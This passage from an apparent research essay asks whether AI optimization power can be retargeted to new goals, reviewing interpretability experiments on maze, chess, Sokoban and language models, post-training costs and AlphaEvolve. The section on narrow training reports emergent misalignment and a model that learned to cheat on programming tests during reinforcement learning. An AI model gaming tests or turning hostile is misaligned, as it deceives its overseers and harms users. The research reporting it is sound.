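Wentworth expects training to favor such a search because a planner can reuse it on parts of a problem. Someone planning a trip abroad has to find a flight, then a way to the airport, then somebody to feed the cat. A search that handles all these subproblems must accept different goals. Researchers would replace only the goal of the outermost search, which would still set its own subgoals.

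### Search and heuristics

Several commenters expected trained networks to rely mostly on learned heuristics rather than search. One pointed out that a network limited to 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then much of its competence, like MuZero's, lies in how it generates those plans, and retargeting the search may not change how it generates them.

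A search that relies on a heuristic could lose most of its power when it is given a new goal. Suppose a chess program has 30 legal moves at each turn, and a heuristic narrows them to the 3 most promising. Looking six moves ahead then means examining 729 lines of play (3⁶) instead of 729 million (30⁶). If a new goal makes the heuristic useless, the program can still search, but 729 lines are too few to cover even the 900 possibilities (30²) two moves ahead.

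Another commenter imagined retargeting the chess engine Stockfish to have as many pawns as possible at some point in the game. Its rules for judging whether a position is winning would no longer help, and its tables of solved endgames would probably need recomputing.

Wentworth replied that many heuristics depend on the environment but not on the goal. For example, a maze solver can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to any destination to guide its search for a real route. A general method could produce a heuristic like this for each new goal. As an example of general problem-solving in people, he described a colleague who had found housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipped books internationally by Christmas and moderated online debates. But he said that most people rarely use this ability and mostly act on stored solutions.

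The maze example shows that general heuristics exist, but not that training will produce them instead of simpler shortcuts that work for a single goal. It is also hard to say what researchers should look for. *Searching for Search*, a post about finding search processes in networks, argues that the range of possible search algorithms is much wider than the usual examples suggest.

### A maze network steered by its cheese channels

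Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, edited a network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always within a 5-by-5 area in the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes toward the corner. Distances in the maze, such as how far the cheese was from the point where the two routes split, partly predicted which way the network went.

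About halfway through the network, the researchers found 11 of 128 channels that marked the position of the cheese. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid that roughly maps onto the maze. To test whether the network used these channels, they replaced the activity in them with activity recorded in another maze. Where the routes split, this changed the network's preferred move in 40% of cases if the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% if it was in the same place.

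They then set a single number in one channel to a high value, and the network often headed for the corresponding part of the maze. They measured this control as the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct step on the direct path to a chosen square. Averaged over all the squares in 13-by-13 mazes, this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11.

These figures describe single steps. If every step had a probability of 0.695, the network would complete a ten-step path without a detour only 2.6% of the time. On real paths, the probability varies from step to step. Control was much better for some squares than others, and it weakened as the chosen square got farther from the route to the top right corner. Moving the cheese itself worked better than any edit, so the network must also have tracked the cheese in ways the researchers hadn't found.

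The edit made the network act as if the cheese were somewhere else, which changes something closer to a belief than a goal. In another experiment, the researchers subtracted the activity that the cheese normally caused, and the network often behaved as if it couldn't see any cheese. Many of the positions they steered it toward were outside the training area, so the network did generalize to new destinations. But the edits don't show that it could pursue a new kind of goal, such as avoiding cheese or visiting two places in order.

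### Look-ahead in a chess network

The maze experiments found something like a goal slot but no search. Research on Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine, found something closer to a search without a goal slot. Leela normally combines a neural network with a separate search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network alone, which chooses a move in a single pass, using about 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker version did not.

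For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the board that altered the best move, such as adding a piece. They then copied the network's activity for one square from the altered board into its calculation for the original. If the solution's third move (counting both players' moves) ended on that square, copying the activity sharply reduced the network's preference for the correct first move. In one layer, the average reduction was equivalent to a fall in that move's probability from 50% to 13%. Copying the activity for most other squares had a far smaller effect.

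The researchers also found a component that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Setting one number in it to zero had a comparable effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Finally, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the third move from the network's activity. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random settings.

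*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that the network compares several lines of play, which Jenner and colleagues did not test. It also reports evidence that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead, though its look-ahead varies greatly with the position.

Look-ahead doesn't always decide the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found thousands of puzzles where the network's middle layers favored the winning move but its final output did not. In these puzzles, look-ahead worked much as usual, but the late layers shifted toward safer play, and the winning moves were often sacrifices. When the researchers weakened the network's tendency to guard against the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong.

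The network still played to win after that edit, but in a different way. The edit also shows that the search might be hard to isolate. Anyone who pointed the look-ahead at a different result would still have to deal with the late layers' bias toward safety, which reflects what usually wins.

Leela may have no separate representation of the goal of winning that could be replaced with another goal. The maze network had to represent the position of the cheese because it varied during training. Leela's training always rewarded winning, so the goal could be built into every judgment about which moves are worth considering. The experiments found representations of moves that are good for winning, and those moves are usually bad for a player trying to lose.

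### Editing plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto marked targets and can't pull them, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a model-free agent, which has no built-in world model or planner. For each square, a probe predicted from the network's activity which way a box would next leave that square, if at all. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time, and the agent sometimes replaced a blocked short route with a longer one. The researchers could steer the agent by changing these planned routes.

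Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, measured how well such edits work on difficult levels. Their probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. They then edited the network's activity and counted how often its behavior changed to match. The last column counts an edit as successful if any of the alternatives they tried worked.

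| What the edit tried to change | Average success | Best-case success |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of a box's next push | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent's next move from a square | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box comes next | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target comes next | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The first row shows that the researchers could change the agent's plan, but not that they could change its goal. When they stopped editing, the agent usually dropped the worse plan they had imposed and found a better one for solving the level.

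Choosing the next target is closer to choosing a goal, and edits to that choice almost always failed. These failures are weak evidence that the network has no editable representation of its goal. The probe for the next target was much less accurate than the one for pushes, so the edits may have missed the right representation. Every target also needs a box eventually, so even a successful edit would only have changed the order in which the network filled the targets.

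The two groups disagree about whether this kind of agent searches. Bush and colleagues say the agent's planning strongly resembles a search from both ends. Taufeeque and colleagues define search as generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest predicted value. They found no representation of a plan's value and concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search in this sense. If nothing in the network scores plans against a goal, researchers can't redirect it as Wentworth proposes, by replacing the standard it uses to score them.

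Other parts of the network might still be reusable for a new goal. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes part of the mechanism. Certain channels store the direction in which a box will leave each square, and the connections between these channels encode how each push changes a box's position. Those facts about movement hold for any goal. Because plans also grow backward from the targets, marking a different square as a target inside the network might produce a plan for reaching it. But the goal would still be to put boxes on marked squares. A goal such as keeping all the boxes apart would require the network to judge an arrangement of boxes, which may take a different process.

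### Planned words and goals in language models

Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model, can choose a rhyme before it writes the line. After a first line ending in "grab it", they found a representation of "rabbit" before the second line began. When they suppressed it and inserted "green" instead, the model wrote a different line that ended in "green", even though that broke the rhyme. But the model had been trained on many sentences leading up to each common word, so the new goal was a very familiar kind.

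Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, looked for goals in a coding model, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Their prompts listed two to four tasks for the model to carry out in order, such as checking whether any words in a list are palindromes. Attention heads carry information between positions in a text, and they identified 122 whose output represented the next task. When they copied this output from the model's processing of a program in one language into its processing of a program in another, the model often began the same task in the new language, so it represented the task separately from the code needed to do it.

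In a further experiment, the researchers fed a broader set of 250 heads information from another prompt's task list while the model worked on its own list. The model carried out the other prompt's next task about 94% of the time.

This is the clearest control over a goal in any of these experiments, but the slot that holds the goal is largely the prompt itself. A transformer can pass a result to a later token (a word or part of a word) only through a higher layer. The researchers could read the goal only from about layer 40 of this 64-layer model onward, which leaves 24 layers to carry it forward, yet the goal lasted well beyond 30 tokens. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model repeatedly rereads the task and compares it with the code written so far, so they kept the other prompt's information in place for every later token. A single edit to the current goal would probably not last,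 because the model would soon read the original task again.

The replacement goals came from prompts the same model could already follow, so the experiment shows how the model switches between goals it can take as instructions, but not that the mechanism works for any goal. The researchers also used the 122 heads to read unstated rules from examples in 39 simple tasks, such as giving a word's opposite. They identified the rule 36% of the time on average, with rates over 80% for opposites and capital cities but under 20% for translation into Spanish or German. The heads may represent some goals better than others, or the method for reading them may be less reliable for some tasks.

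*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examines a language model moving through a grid toward a goal. Probes recovered a rough map with the positions of the agent and the goal, and plans several moves long. The agent's performance also held up under changes to the grid that preserved its difficulty. These results are evidence that the model represents where it is going, but they don't show that editing the goal's position in that representation would redirect the agent.

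### An experiment to tell search from separate routines

A better test would give a network goals that training never rewarded. Researchers could train a Sokoban agent only on the normal game, then edit its internals to make it line up all the boxes in one row or leave each box diagonally next to a target. To match the difficulty of the old and new goals, they could use an ordinary puzzle-solving program to select levels where the shortest solutions are equally long and random play succeeds equally often. They would then compare the agent's optimization power for each goal, with the same amount of computation.

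They would need two other agents for comparison. One would train on many goals, with the current goal as an input, to show whether the editing method works when a network does have a goal slot. The other would train directly on each new goal, to show what a network of that size can achieve.

If the network contains a goal-neutral search, the same kind of edit should redirect it to any goal the network's concepts can express, and the agent should score about the same number of bits on each. Disabling the search should hurt performance on all of them. If the network instead has separate routines, edits should work best for goals close to the trained one, and disabling one routine should hurt performance on only some goals.

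The network might also combine a general search with heuristics for the old goal. In that case, the agent would pursue the new goal poorly at first but improve with more time to search. In the chess example, a program that lost its heuristic would need to examine a million times as many lines of play to look equally far ahead. The extra computation an agent needs to match its old performance would show how much of its power depended on the original goal.

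## What does the cost of redirecting pretrained models show?

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict text, and developers then routinely redirect it to follow instructions, solve mathematical problems or write software. If a new objective takes very little training compared with pretraining, that might suggest that the model already had the ability and that the ability was not specific to predicting text. If so, retraining independence would hold for these models.

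If a pretrained model needs little further training to pursue a new goal, that could mean its ability would serve any goal, or that the new goal is close to what pretraining rewarded. Predicting text well requires much of the same knowledge as answering questions, because the text includes people answering questions, proving theorems and repairing programs. A model that can predict a physics textbook therefore needs little more training to explain physics. To tell the two explanations apart, we need to know how the amount of training required grows as goals become less familiar.

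The cost of redirecting a model can also mean the money developers spend on compute, the number of examples or scored attempts they have to supply, or how many of the model's parameters (the internal numbers that determine its behavior) the training changes. A redirection can be low on one of these measures and high on another. All three depend on how well the model has to do at the new goal.

### Compute

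InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from GPT-3 in 2022, is the classic example of redirecting a pretrained model with little compute. GPT-3 could continue a text fluently but often ignored instructions. OpenAI first fine-tuned it on demonstrations written by people, then used reinforcement learning to train it to produce answers that people preferred. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that the two stages took about 0.1% and 0.2% of the compute used for pretraining. OpenAI's own figures for the largest model put the second stage at about 1.6%, including training on some extra pretraining text.

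Human judges preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, but InstructGPT improved little or not at all on standard language tests. One would expect this pattern if the further training mostly changed how the model used abilities it already had. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on the project, also reports that InstructGPT could follow instructions to summarize code, and sometimes instructions in other languages, although both were very rare in the fine-tuning data. GPT-3 could do these tasks too, but only with careful prompting.

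DeepSeek's R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, cost more relative to its base model. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the company spent $294,000 on R1 and about $6 million on the base model, a ratio of about 5%. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* notes that outside estimates for the base model run from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, which would make the ratio much smaller. The cost ratio also overstates the ratio of computation, because reinforcement learning tends to use chips less efficiently than pretraining. Epoch AI, a research institute, assumes in its cost estimates that pretraining uses 15% to 35% of a chip's peak speed and reinforcement learning 5% to 20%.

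Such figures usually leave out failed attempts. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an openly documented model, describes fine-tuning it at four learning rates, with each run using 256 chips for 36 hours. At the report's price of $2 per chip-hour, the four runs cost about $74,000, and three of them served only to find the best learning rate. Pretraining still took most of the chip-hours.

At some companies the balance has since reversed.

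| Model | Further training compared with pretraining |
|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | Under 2% of compute |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | About 5% of cost |
| Grok 4 (2025) | Reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" |
| Composer 1.5 (February 2026) | More than 100% of compute |
| Composer 2.5 (May 2026) | Perhaps 570% of compute |

The last three rows rest on the companies' own statements. xAI trained Grok 4 on a cluster of 200,000 chips. Cursor sells a programming tool, and its *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) says that the company scaled up reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same pretrained model, using more compute than pretraining had. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* says that 85% of that model's compute went into "additional training and RL" on top of an open model, Kimi K2.5. If the other 15% was the original pretraining, the later training used nearly six times as much compute.

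These figures don't contradict the ones for InstructGPT. Cursor's earlier model, Composer 1, could already write software, so the later runs added skill at a goal the model already had. Training a model to excel at a task can take orders of magnitude more computation than training it to be competent. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates from OpenAI's published results that it takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from giving a model 100 times as much computation when it answers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* replies that the data are thin and that reinforcement learning has probably become more efficient since.

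Even when further training uses most of the compute, its results depend on pretraining. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush says Cursor's researchers found that lower prediction error in pretraining led to better performance after reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that, for a very small model of 20 million parameters, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total compute budget grew, because reinforcement learning was worth starting only once pretraining had produced a good enough model. In the theoretical model of *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), the best share for reinforcement learning rises with the budget and then falls, but pretraining gets the most compute at every budget.

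### Examples and changed parameters

The number of examples varies as much as the compute. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) describes training a 30-billion-parameter model to gold-medal level with 338,000 worked solutions and 25,000 problems for reinforcement learning. The developers of another model of the same size used roughly 26.6 million examples, but those examples covered many more subjects. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which a thousand worked solutions were enough to teach mathematical reasoning, and other work in which reinforcement learning on a single problem produced gains.

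Morris and colleagues themselves asked how few parameters the training has to change. They started from low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning cheaply. A network stores most of its parameters in large grids, or matrices. LoRA leaves such a matrix W alone and adds the product of two thin ones:

W′ = W + BA

If W is a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At LoRA's smallest setting, B is a single column and A a single row, so training adjusts only 8,192 numbers. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* argues that it seems wasteful to use a terabit of parameters to record what a model learned from a megabit or gigabit of data. Hugging Face's guide to reproducing the results, also titled *LoRA Without Regret*, reports that the lab found LoRA, set up correctly, can match ordinary fine-tuning with about 67% of the compute.

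TinyLoRA, the method Morris and colleagues propose, goes much further:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … )Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from W and pick out the directions in which it has the strongest effect. The P's are small random matrices that never change. Training adjusts only the v's, and every layer can share the same ones, so changing a single v can shift the whole network in a random direction. The table shows percent accuracy for a Qwen model with 7.6 billion parameters after reinforcement learning on mathematics. GSM8K is a set of school-level word problems, and the average includes five harder tests.

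| Parameters trained | GSM8K | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 91.8 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 92.2 | 53.2 |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7 | 55.2 |

Training 13 parameters produced about two thirds of the average gain from training the whole model, and training 196 produced 87% of it. The headline claim about GSM8K is weaker than it looks, because the paper describes a rise from 76% to 91%, but the results above show this model at 88.2% before training and a smaller one at 76%. The first and last rows also come from an earlier study, so differences in testing may account for some of the gain.

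Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, replaced reinforcement learning with a search over a few adjustable parameters. Their program tries a setting, counts how many practice problems the model solves, and uses a statistical estimate to choose the next setting. Across ten models, with four or fewer parameters, the search did at least as well overall as reinforcement learning while using about 30% of the training compute. When they optimized the model's single most likely answer, the search on average passed reinforcement learning's final score after about 2,000 answers, while reinforcement learning used 101,000.

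Thirteen 16-bit parameters hold 208 bits, or 26 bytes. That is just enough to store the sentence "Think it through carefully", but too little to contain a method for solving word problems. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was already in the model and that training changed only the style of its answers, for example by making them longer.

A short update also can't have memorized the answers, and *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses this idea to derive guarantees. In a simple version, there are only 2²⁰⁸ possible settings of the dials, so it is unlikely that any of them fits thousands of problems by luck. With 7,500 practice problems and 95% confidence, the model's accuracy on new problems of the same kind is lower than its accuracy in practice by at most

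√( (208 × ln 2 + ln 20) / (2 × 7,500) ) ≈ 0.10

or 10 percentage points. With 7.6 billion parameters the same formula gives no useful limit. The guarantee assumes, however, that the base model had not seen the problems during pretraining.

Two further findings limit what one can conclude. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and with fewer than five they barely improved. Imitating worked solutions reached 83% on GSM8K with 13 parameters, much worse than reinforcement learning at this scale. Morris and colleagues explain that worked solutions contain many details, such as wording, that are irrelevant to getting the answer right, and the model has to absorb them all. A reward gives at most one bit per attempt, but that bit indicates whether the answer is right.

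Learning one bit per attempt can be very slow. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* points out that an attempt at a long task may take a million tokens. At that rate, learning 208 bits would take about 208 million tokens, which is feasible. Learning a gigabit of new material would take 10¹⁵ tokens, far more than the tens of trillions used in pretraining. Reinforcement learning on long tasks is therefore practical only if the model needs to learn very little from it.

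### Random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Rulin Shao and colleagues, 2025) showed how little that can be. In ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics, a program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones. Shao and colleagues rewarded answers at random instead. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a standard test still rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026). Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse, and the Qwen model's gains largely disappeared on problems from a newer competition.

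Researchers disagree about the cause. Shao and colleagues pointed to clipping, a cap on how far one update can change the probability of each token. Even if the rewards are meaningless, the cap can make likely behavior more likely. Qwen models often reason by writing code, which works well for them, so more of it would raise their scores. Critics calculated that clipping's effect is too small to be the cause. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's answers are.

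Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. When researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem, it reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, while a Llama model did so for 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore trained the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards steadily improved its performance, random rewards produced small, unstable gains at best, and reversed rewards made its performance collapse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise argues that meaningless rewards push Qwen models from reasoning toward retrieving stored answers.

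Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that random rewards produced gains on synthetic problems too, so memorized tests can't fully explain the gains. They applied the same reinforcement learning to copies of an OLMo model saved at different points in its training. Early copies hardly improved even with correct rewards. Later ones improved with correct rewards but hardly with random ones. With copies saved after training had moved to more selective data, some runs with random rewards also reached high accuracy.

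The difference came partly from the model. Mao and colleagues trained two copies on identical answers with identical random rewards. With one set of answers, the later copy gained an average of 4.5 points and the earlier copy gained 0.6. With the other set, the average gains were 13.7 and 2.9 points. The prompt also mattered. When they replaced every question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%.

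The largest of these numbers warrant some caution because they come from the best of many runs. Choosing the best of 32 runs by test score adds up to 5 bits of information about the correct answers, which the random rewards were supposed to exclude. The average gains are smaller but aren't affected by this selection.

Mao and colleagues call what they are measuring reachability:

Reach(θ) = the highest expected performance on a task that any allowed training procedure can attain from model θ within a given budget

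This is close to a formal statement of retraining independence, and it shows that a model's current score poorly predicts how hard it is to redirect. Two copies of a model each solved 3.5% of a set of arithmetic problems, but when both were trained with the same correct rewards, their best runs reached 8.5% and 55%.

A random reward contains no information about what the developer wants. If a model trained on random rewards improves anyway, the training has strengthened a habit the model already had, and the goal came from the instruction in the prompt rather than from the reward. A study that reports a gain from little training as evidence that models are easy to redirect should therefore also report the gain from random rewards.

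### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

If training only strengthens existing habits, a model's range after redirection can't exceed its range before. Yang Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that this is largely true of reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. They compared trained models with their base models by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. For a problem that a model solves with probability p on each attempt,

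pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A base model that solves a problem on 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Training might raise the success rate per attempt from 1% to 90%, which would greatly help a user who asks once but add little for one who can ask 256 times and recognize the right answer. Yue and colleagues found that trained models did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. By this measure, training had made the models more reliable but slightly reduced the range of problems they could solve.

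With many attempts, a model can also reach the right answer by luck. If answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues checked some of the hardest cases by hand and found that most included at least one sound chain of reasoning, so luck alone doesn't explain the result.

The main reply came the same year in *ProRL*, in which Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for over 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. The trained model then solved some kinds of problem that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had. They concluded that earlier studies had stopped training too soon and covered too few subjects. The gain took a lot of compute. *DeepSearch* (2025) lists the run at 16,000 GPU-hours, which raised average accuracy on mathematics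 from 49.5% to 60.1%, and notes that returns diminish as such runs get longer.

Other results are mixed. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, the Qwen model trained with correct rewards surpassed the best of the original model's 16 attempts on fresh arithmetic problems, but a Llama model didn't. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* found that for larger models, more reinforcement learning left pass@16 nearly unchanged and sometimes lowered it slightly. Epoch AI holds that reinforcement learning has let models do some tasks they couldn't do before with any amount of computation at answering time.

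Both sides can be right about different tasks. Training mostly makes success more frequent on tasks the base model already solves occasionally. Long training on tasks of graded difficulty can also teach the model hard tasks it never solved before. But reinforcement learning has to start from something the model sometimes does. If a model achieves a goal once in a million attempts, the first reward will take about a million attempts on average, unless partial successes are also rewarded. Two goals that are equally hard for an ideal agent can therefore require vastly different amounts of training because the base model happens to achieve one of them more often.

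### Narrow training with broad effects

Redirecting a model can also change more than its trainers intended. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which an assistant supplied insecure code without saying so. The resulting model gave hostile or harmful answers to selected open questions unrelated to programming about 20% of the time, which the original model almost never did. They called this emergent misalignment. A model trained on similar code did not change in this way when the user in each example asked for insecure code for a computer-security class.

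Follow-up studies found the effect in other models and with other narrow data, such as bad medical advice. OpenAI researchers traced it partly to an internal feature associated with morally dubious characters in text, and reversed it by fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples. Anthropic researchers reported a similar effect in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tests during reinforcement learning. The effect largely disappeared when the prompt presented the cheating as acceptable.

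These results fit badly with the idea that a goal is a single replaceable part. The models had learned concepts in which insecure code, bad advice and hostility go together, so training on one affected the others. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly. They found that they could make a model give bad medical advice but otherwise behave normally only by adding a penalty for changes in its behavior on other subjects. A change that made the model behave badly across subjects fit the training examples better for its size, and was more stable, than the change limited to medical advice.

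Emergent misalignment is evidence about which goals a given model can easily be trained toward. It is much weaker evidence about whether optimization power is independent of the goal, because giving a hostile answer to a question takes little skill. None of these percentages measures how well the model could carry out a harmful plan compared with a harmless one of equal difficulty.

Researchers have measured lost ability directly, but on old tasks. OpenAI found that its reinforcement learning made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 at some reading-comprehension and translation tests, and that mixing in pretraining text recovered most of the loss. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2025) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics, using either about 100,000 question-answer pairs or about 20 billion tokens of text. Models trained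 with LoRA usually learned less of the new subject but kept more of their performance elsewhere. Idan Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than imitation does, and that the amount of forgetting depends on how far training moves the model's behavior on the new task.

A system that forgets old skills while learning new ones might still score as many bits on the new goal as it once did on the old one. But if some of the forgotten skills are general, such as reading carefully, losing them could lower its optimization power for later goals. Redirecting it repeatedly would then take more training than a single redirection suggests.

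### Cost as the length of a description

One way to interpret these findings is to count the bits a model would need, beyond what it has already learned, to become good at a new goal. These bits would describe the goal and any skills the model lacks. The total is small for a goal that people often write about and large for one that depends on unfamiliar distinctions.

Here the trained model replaces the arbitrary programming language in Kosoy's measure. This works for explaining how hard the model is to redirect, but it makes the length useless as an independent measure of a goal's difficulty.

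On this reading, 208 bits could do much to redirect Qwen to mathematics because pretraining had supplied the rest of what it needed. Twenty billion tokens of text contain far more that a model didn't already know, which would explain why small updates weren't enough for that text. "Give bad advice" is a shorter addition than "give bad advice about medicine and nothing else", so training tends to produce the broader change unless it penalizes bad advice on other subjects. Random rewards add no information, so they help only a model that already has what it needs.

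The reading doesn't explain compute nearly as well. Kulkarni and colleagues' search and ordinary reinforcement learning adjusted the same few parameters, so their updates had equally short descriptions, but one used less than a third as much training compute as the other. A short description can take a lot of compute to find. Cursor's long runs may have added a great deal of new skill, or they may have used most of their compute searching for a fairly small change, and the amount of compute doesn't show which.

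Experiments that easily redirect models to familiar goals are weak evidence about unfamiliar ones. Nearly all the experiments above used school and competition mathematics, programming or ordinary conversation, which are among the best-documented human activities. Morris and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over even to science or creative writing. This limitation matters more for Soares's argument than for misuse, because a goal that arises by accident in training need not correspond to anything in human writing. But such a goal may have a short description in the model's internal representations, even if it looks strange to people.

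### Equally hard goals at different distances

To find out how cost depends on a task's familiarity, researchers would have to keep task difficulty fixed and vary only how far the tasks are from the training data. Mao and colleagues come closest, but they varied the amount of pretraining and kept the tasks much the same.

Sorting would be a simple place to start. Suppose a model receives eight words with different initials and must arrange them by first letter, in an order of letters that its trainers have chosen but never state. There are 40,320 possible arrangements, so a correct one scores 15.3 bits by Yudkowsky's measure, whichever order the trainers chose. A sorting program also needs the same number of comparisons for every such order.

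| Order of the letters | Practice in ordinary text | Description, given what the model knows |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabetical | Very common | Very short |
| Reverse alphabetical | Uncommon | Short |
| Keyboard (Q, W, E, R, …) | Almost none | Short |
| A fixed random order | None | About 88 bits |

The researchers would retrain copies of one base model for each order, using the same method and a range of amounts of training, and record how many bits each copy scores. Rewarding only perfect answers would make early rewards too rare, so they should give partial credit for each pair of words in the right order. They would also train a randomly initialized network for each order. The letters are arbitrary symbols to that network, so all four orders should take about the same amount of training, and any differences in the pretrained copies would have to come from pretraining.

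The keyboard order separates two explanations that usually predict the same result. If the difficulty of redirecting a model depends on the length of the order's description, the keyboard order should be nearly as easy as the alphabetical one, because the model already knows the keyboard layout and the description can be short. If the difficulty depends on how much the model has practiced the order, the keyboard order should be closer in difficulty to the random one.

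Sorting takes little planning, so the researchers would need to repeat the comparison with longer tasks. They would also need to look at where each copy's score levels off, not just how fast it rises. If the copy trained on the random order starts later but also ends near 15 bits, the model needed only to learn the goal, and its optimization power carried over. If it stays at 9 bits however long the training continues, while the others reach 15, then part of its power was specific to the familiar goals.

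## Do current systems work equally well for any objective they are handed?

Users can give many current AI systems a new objective without retraining them, either by typing an instruction or by writing a program that scores the system's attempts. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, accepts both, and mathematicians have tried it on dozens of objectives.

### How AlphaEvolve works

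A user gives AlphaEvolve written instructions, an initial program and an evaluator, which runs candidate programs and scores them. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the cycle that AlphaEvolve then repeats. It picks some of the programs it has found so far, and a language model reads them and proposes changes. The evaluator scores the changed programs, and the best ones join the collection for the next round. The selection rule also preserves some variety among the programs.

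Suppose a user wants to join 50 points with as many lines as possible without creating any triangles or four-sided loops. An ordinary search would add or remove one line at a time, but AlphaEvolve changes programs, and in its usual mode each program is a search method. The program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best network found so far, and is scored on the best network it finds. One slow call to the language model can therefore start a fast search through millions of networks.

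This cycle doesn't change the language model's parameters, so a new objective needs no training. The selection step works the same way whatever the evaluator measures, but how useful the model's proposals are depends on the objective. If the evaluator gave every network an unrelated random score, AlphaEvolve would still run, but by the no-free-lunch theorem it would do no better on average than trying networks at random without repeats.

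### Results on 67 problems

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. It matched the best known results on most of them and improved on several. The table gives examples of successes and failures.

| Objective | Best known result | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
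| Fit the most equal spheres around a central one in 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 |
| Pack 11 unit cubes into the smallest cube | Side of 2.912 | Side of 2.895 |
| Find a set of integers with many sums and few differences | Exponent of 1.060 | 1.122 |
| Find a set of integers with many differences and few sums | Exponent of 1.272 | About 1.21 |
| Find the longest sequence of +1s and −1s with discrepancy 2 | 1,160 terms | 200 terms, or 380 with a hint |

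Discrepancy 2 means that the running total of every second term, every third term, or every d-th term for any d never goes above 2 or below −2. Mathematicians have proved that the longest such sequence has 1,160 terms, so AlphaEvolve fell far short of a result it could in principle have reached.

Other failures are harder to interpret. AlphaEvolve looked for counterexamples to several conjectures and found none, which may be because the conjectures are true.

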